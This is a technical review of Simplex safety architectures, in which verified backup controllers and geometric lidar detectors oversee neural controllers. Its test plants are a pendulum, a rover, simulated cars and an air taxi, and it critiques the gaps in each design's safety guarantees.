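The first test plant was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The backup controller multiplies the deviation from the upright position by fixed gains. Its recoverable region is an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x contains two angles and their rates of change.

The decision module computes xᵀPx every 2 milliseconds. The backup takes over if the value reaches 1 or the network has not sent a fresh command. The network gets control back when the value falls below 0.1. In one test, somebody pushed the pendulum, and it drifted toward instability under the network's control. The backup took over, steadied it, and returned control.

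The switching logic added very little overhead. In 10,000 measurements, computing xᵀPx took at most 0.4 microseconds and choosing the controller took at most 3.1. The full round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest finished only 24 microseconds before the deadline. A later run could well miss the deadline, so the check for fresh commands matters.

The safety argument has a gap because the decision module tests the current state rather than the state that the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires a one-step prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. The first reason is weak, since near the upright position a linear prediction takes about as many multiplications as xᵀPx. The second is reasonable but empirical.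 They sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model by 5%, and found no state from which the backup failed.

The test also treats the rates of change as exact, although the sensors measure only the angles.

### A rover in a corridor

The second plant was a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, which drove along a 20-meter corridor with two bends. Its network set the speed and turning rate from three distances measured by lidar, a laser scanner. A camera detected the code marking the end of the course, but the safe domain used only the lidar, which measures distance directly.

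The backup limits the rover's speed according to which of three surrounding zones an obstacle enters. The limit is 1.5 m/s for the outer zone and 1 m/s for the middle zone. If an obstacle enters the inner zone, the rover stops until a person lets it continue. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the floor was slippery.

They tested the rover in three dangerous situations:

- They commanded nearly full speed toward a wall, and the limits stopped the rover before it hit.
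- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The safe domain ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar scans.
- They doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover finished the course at reduced speed in places, without an emergency stop.

The imitation attack changed only the network's output and included no attempt to break through the hypervisor, so it tested the speed limits more than the isolation.

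Passing a message to the other domain and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials, which is negligible in a 100-millisecond period. All 3,000 recorded cycles of the safety software met their deadline. But the rover's safe domain ran a stripped-down Linux, while the pendulum's ran a real-time operating system, so measurements are the only evidence for the rover's timing.

Isolation helps checks finish in time (assumption 5), but the decision module still relies on accurate sensor readings (assumption 4). That is reasonable in a corridor, where the nearest lidar reading is a fair measure of free space. On a road, however, many laser beams hit the ground, so the software has to work out which ones hit an obstacle.

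### A simple detector that checks the neural one

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. It examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the driving software did not detect a truck or barrier in the car's path, and in the fourth it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored her.

In this design, ordinary self-driving software with neural networks drives the car. A second detector applies plain geometry to lidar data. If it finds an obstacle that the car might hit and that the networks have not reported, the safety layer brakes.

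The second detector can be simple because it only has to detect whether something is there and how close it is, without distinguishing a truck from a pedestrian. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle makes the car brake needlessly, but overestimating it is dangerous, so the amount of overestimation needs a strict bound.

The lidar sends out a stack of laser beams at different angles. The line between the points where two neighboring beams land is level on a flat road and vertical on an upright obstacle. The algorithm starts at the nearest point on the ground, works upward, and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

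If two neighboring beams hit an upright surface, the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps. At least one step must then be 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm will always mark the obstacle. The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle farther away must be taller to guarantee that two beams hit it. The group first published this analysis in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which also covers obstacles that lean or hang above the ground.

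The detection distance leads to a speed limit. Let D be the distance within which detection is certain, minus a small margin. Let a be the car's deceleration and L the longest delay before it brakes. The highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

(The 2022 paper prints the last term under the square root by mistake.)

For the simulated car, a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, and the limit is 17.7 m/s (about 40 mph). D is therefore only about 21 m for obstacles 0.75 m tall, although the lidar has a range of 100 m.

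The design therefore relies only on the simple detector finding every obstacle above a certain height while the car still has room to stop. This replaces the broader Assumption 4, which required complete knowledge of the car's surroundings.

### Where the detection guarantee ends

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles, and Bansal and colleagues extend it to obstacles that are moving away, but it does not cover a car pulling out from a side road.

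The lidar also works only if its laser beams return to the sensor. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. The simulated car's safe speed would fall to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in fog, and the software would have to know how thick the fog is. Unusually absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces can make the lidar fail in any weather.

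Another gap is in the software. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but later steps, which group the points and filter out noise, could still discard a real obstacle.

The delay of 0.01 s is too optimistic as well. In the group's measurements, the detector took up to 38 milliseconds and the remaining checks up to 10, for a total of 48. With that delay, the limit falls slightly, to 17.4 m/s. The delay should also include the wait for the next lidar scan.

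Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison matched 7,402 to detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes, which left no missed obstacles. But the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 7,565.

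The evaluation also included 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's path. At starting speeds below 17.7 m/s, Perception Simplex with a blinded neural detector had the same outcomes as a car that braked fully from the start. Some of those runs still ended in collisions, because a car that starts 10 m from an obstacle at 15 m/s cannot stop in time. At higher speeds, Perception Simplex had more collisions than the car that braked fully from the start.

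### Measuring the brakes while moving

The speed limit also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. Assuming a fixed worst-case deceleration is safe but keeps the vehicle slow. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates an air taxi's available deceleration during flight. The software compares predicted and measured motion to make each estimate, then uses the lowest recent one.

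The worst case, with strong wind, a full load and two failed engines, was 1.34 m/s². Under ideal conditions the vehicle could reach 4.69 m/s². With the live estimate, a simulated landing from 100 m took 34% less time, and no simulation ended in a collision.

This approach leaves a gap in the guarantee. If an engine fails while the taxi is descending at the higher limit, the software lowers the limit at once, but the taxi needs time to slow down. Until it does, its stopping distance can exceed the distance at which detection is certain. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave it to future work.

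### Letting the two detectors cooperate

Perception Simplex can respond to a missed obstacle only by braking, and it has no information about where the lanes are. A car parked beside the lane can therefore make the vehicle stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops with two links between the neural software and the safety layer.

The first link goes from the safety layer to the neural software. When the safety layer finds a missed obstacle, it reports the location and requests a new plan. It then checks the plan and brakes if the plan fails the check. As in Black-Box Simplex, the plan can come from an untrusted source. The proof assumes that replanning is instantaneous, so a real system must also brake if no new plan arrives by a deadline.

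The second link goes the other way, sending lane boundaries from the neural software to the safety layer. It is more controversial because safety standards normally keep unverified information out of the safety layer. Using these boundaries, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighboring lane, and ignores anything farther out.

Bansal and colleagues allow this link only for functions that neither feed into the neural obstacle detector nor take input from it. They prove that if the lane boundaries are correct, a missed obstacle cannot cause a failure. They also prove that an earlier stage of the neural detector must not feed the safety layer, because one fault could then cause errors in both detectors.

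The simulated tests used stationary obstacles that the neural software had missed, with 10 runs per system and position:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural software alone | Collided in every run | Finished 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 1 of 10 runs |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 7 of 10 runs |

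No run in the last column had a collision. The lane link clearly prevented needless stops, but the runs that finished took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the neural software alone. The lidar scanned only twice a second. If the car in the 2022 simulations had to wait half a second for a scan, its speed limit would fall from 17.7 to about 14.4 m/s.

The driving network in these tests could not accept new constraints, so the researchers tested the replanning link in another simulator. There the car finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. They have not yet tested both links in one system.

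### When one fault affects both detectors

The lane link makes the safety layer depend on a neural network's output. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new failure modes, because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Their own formula contradicts this. Suppose the network gets the lanes wrong and also misses an obstacle, and that

- the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action with probability 10%,
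- the missed obstacle does so with probability 50% if nothing corrects it, and
- the lane error misleads the safety layer with probability 80%.

The probability of an unsafe action is then 10% with Perception Simplex, 46% with the lane link, and 55% with the neural software alone, so the link removes most of the protection in this case.

How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. The independence condition allows a shared cause, since two functions can depend on the same earlier stage without feeding into each other. In the tests, the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections came from a single end-to-end network, so they probably shared much of their computation. A fault in that shared computation could make the network miss a parked car and shift the lane boundary at the same time. The safety layer would then detect the car but place it in the next lane,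 and would only release the throttle.

The experiments could not reveal a simultaneous failure of obstacle and lane detection. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, which left the lane detection intact. A lane detector with its own network and sensor would make a joint failure less likely, though bad weather could still affect both.
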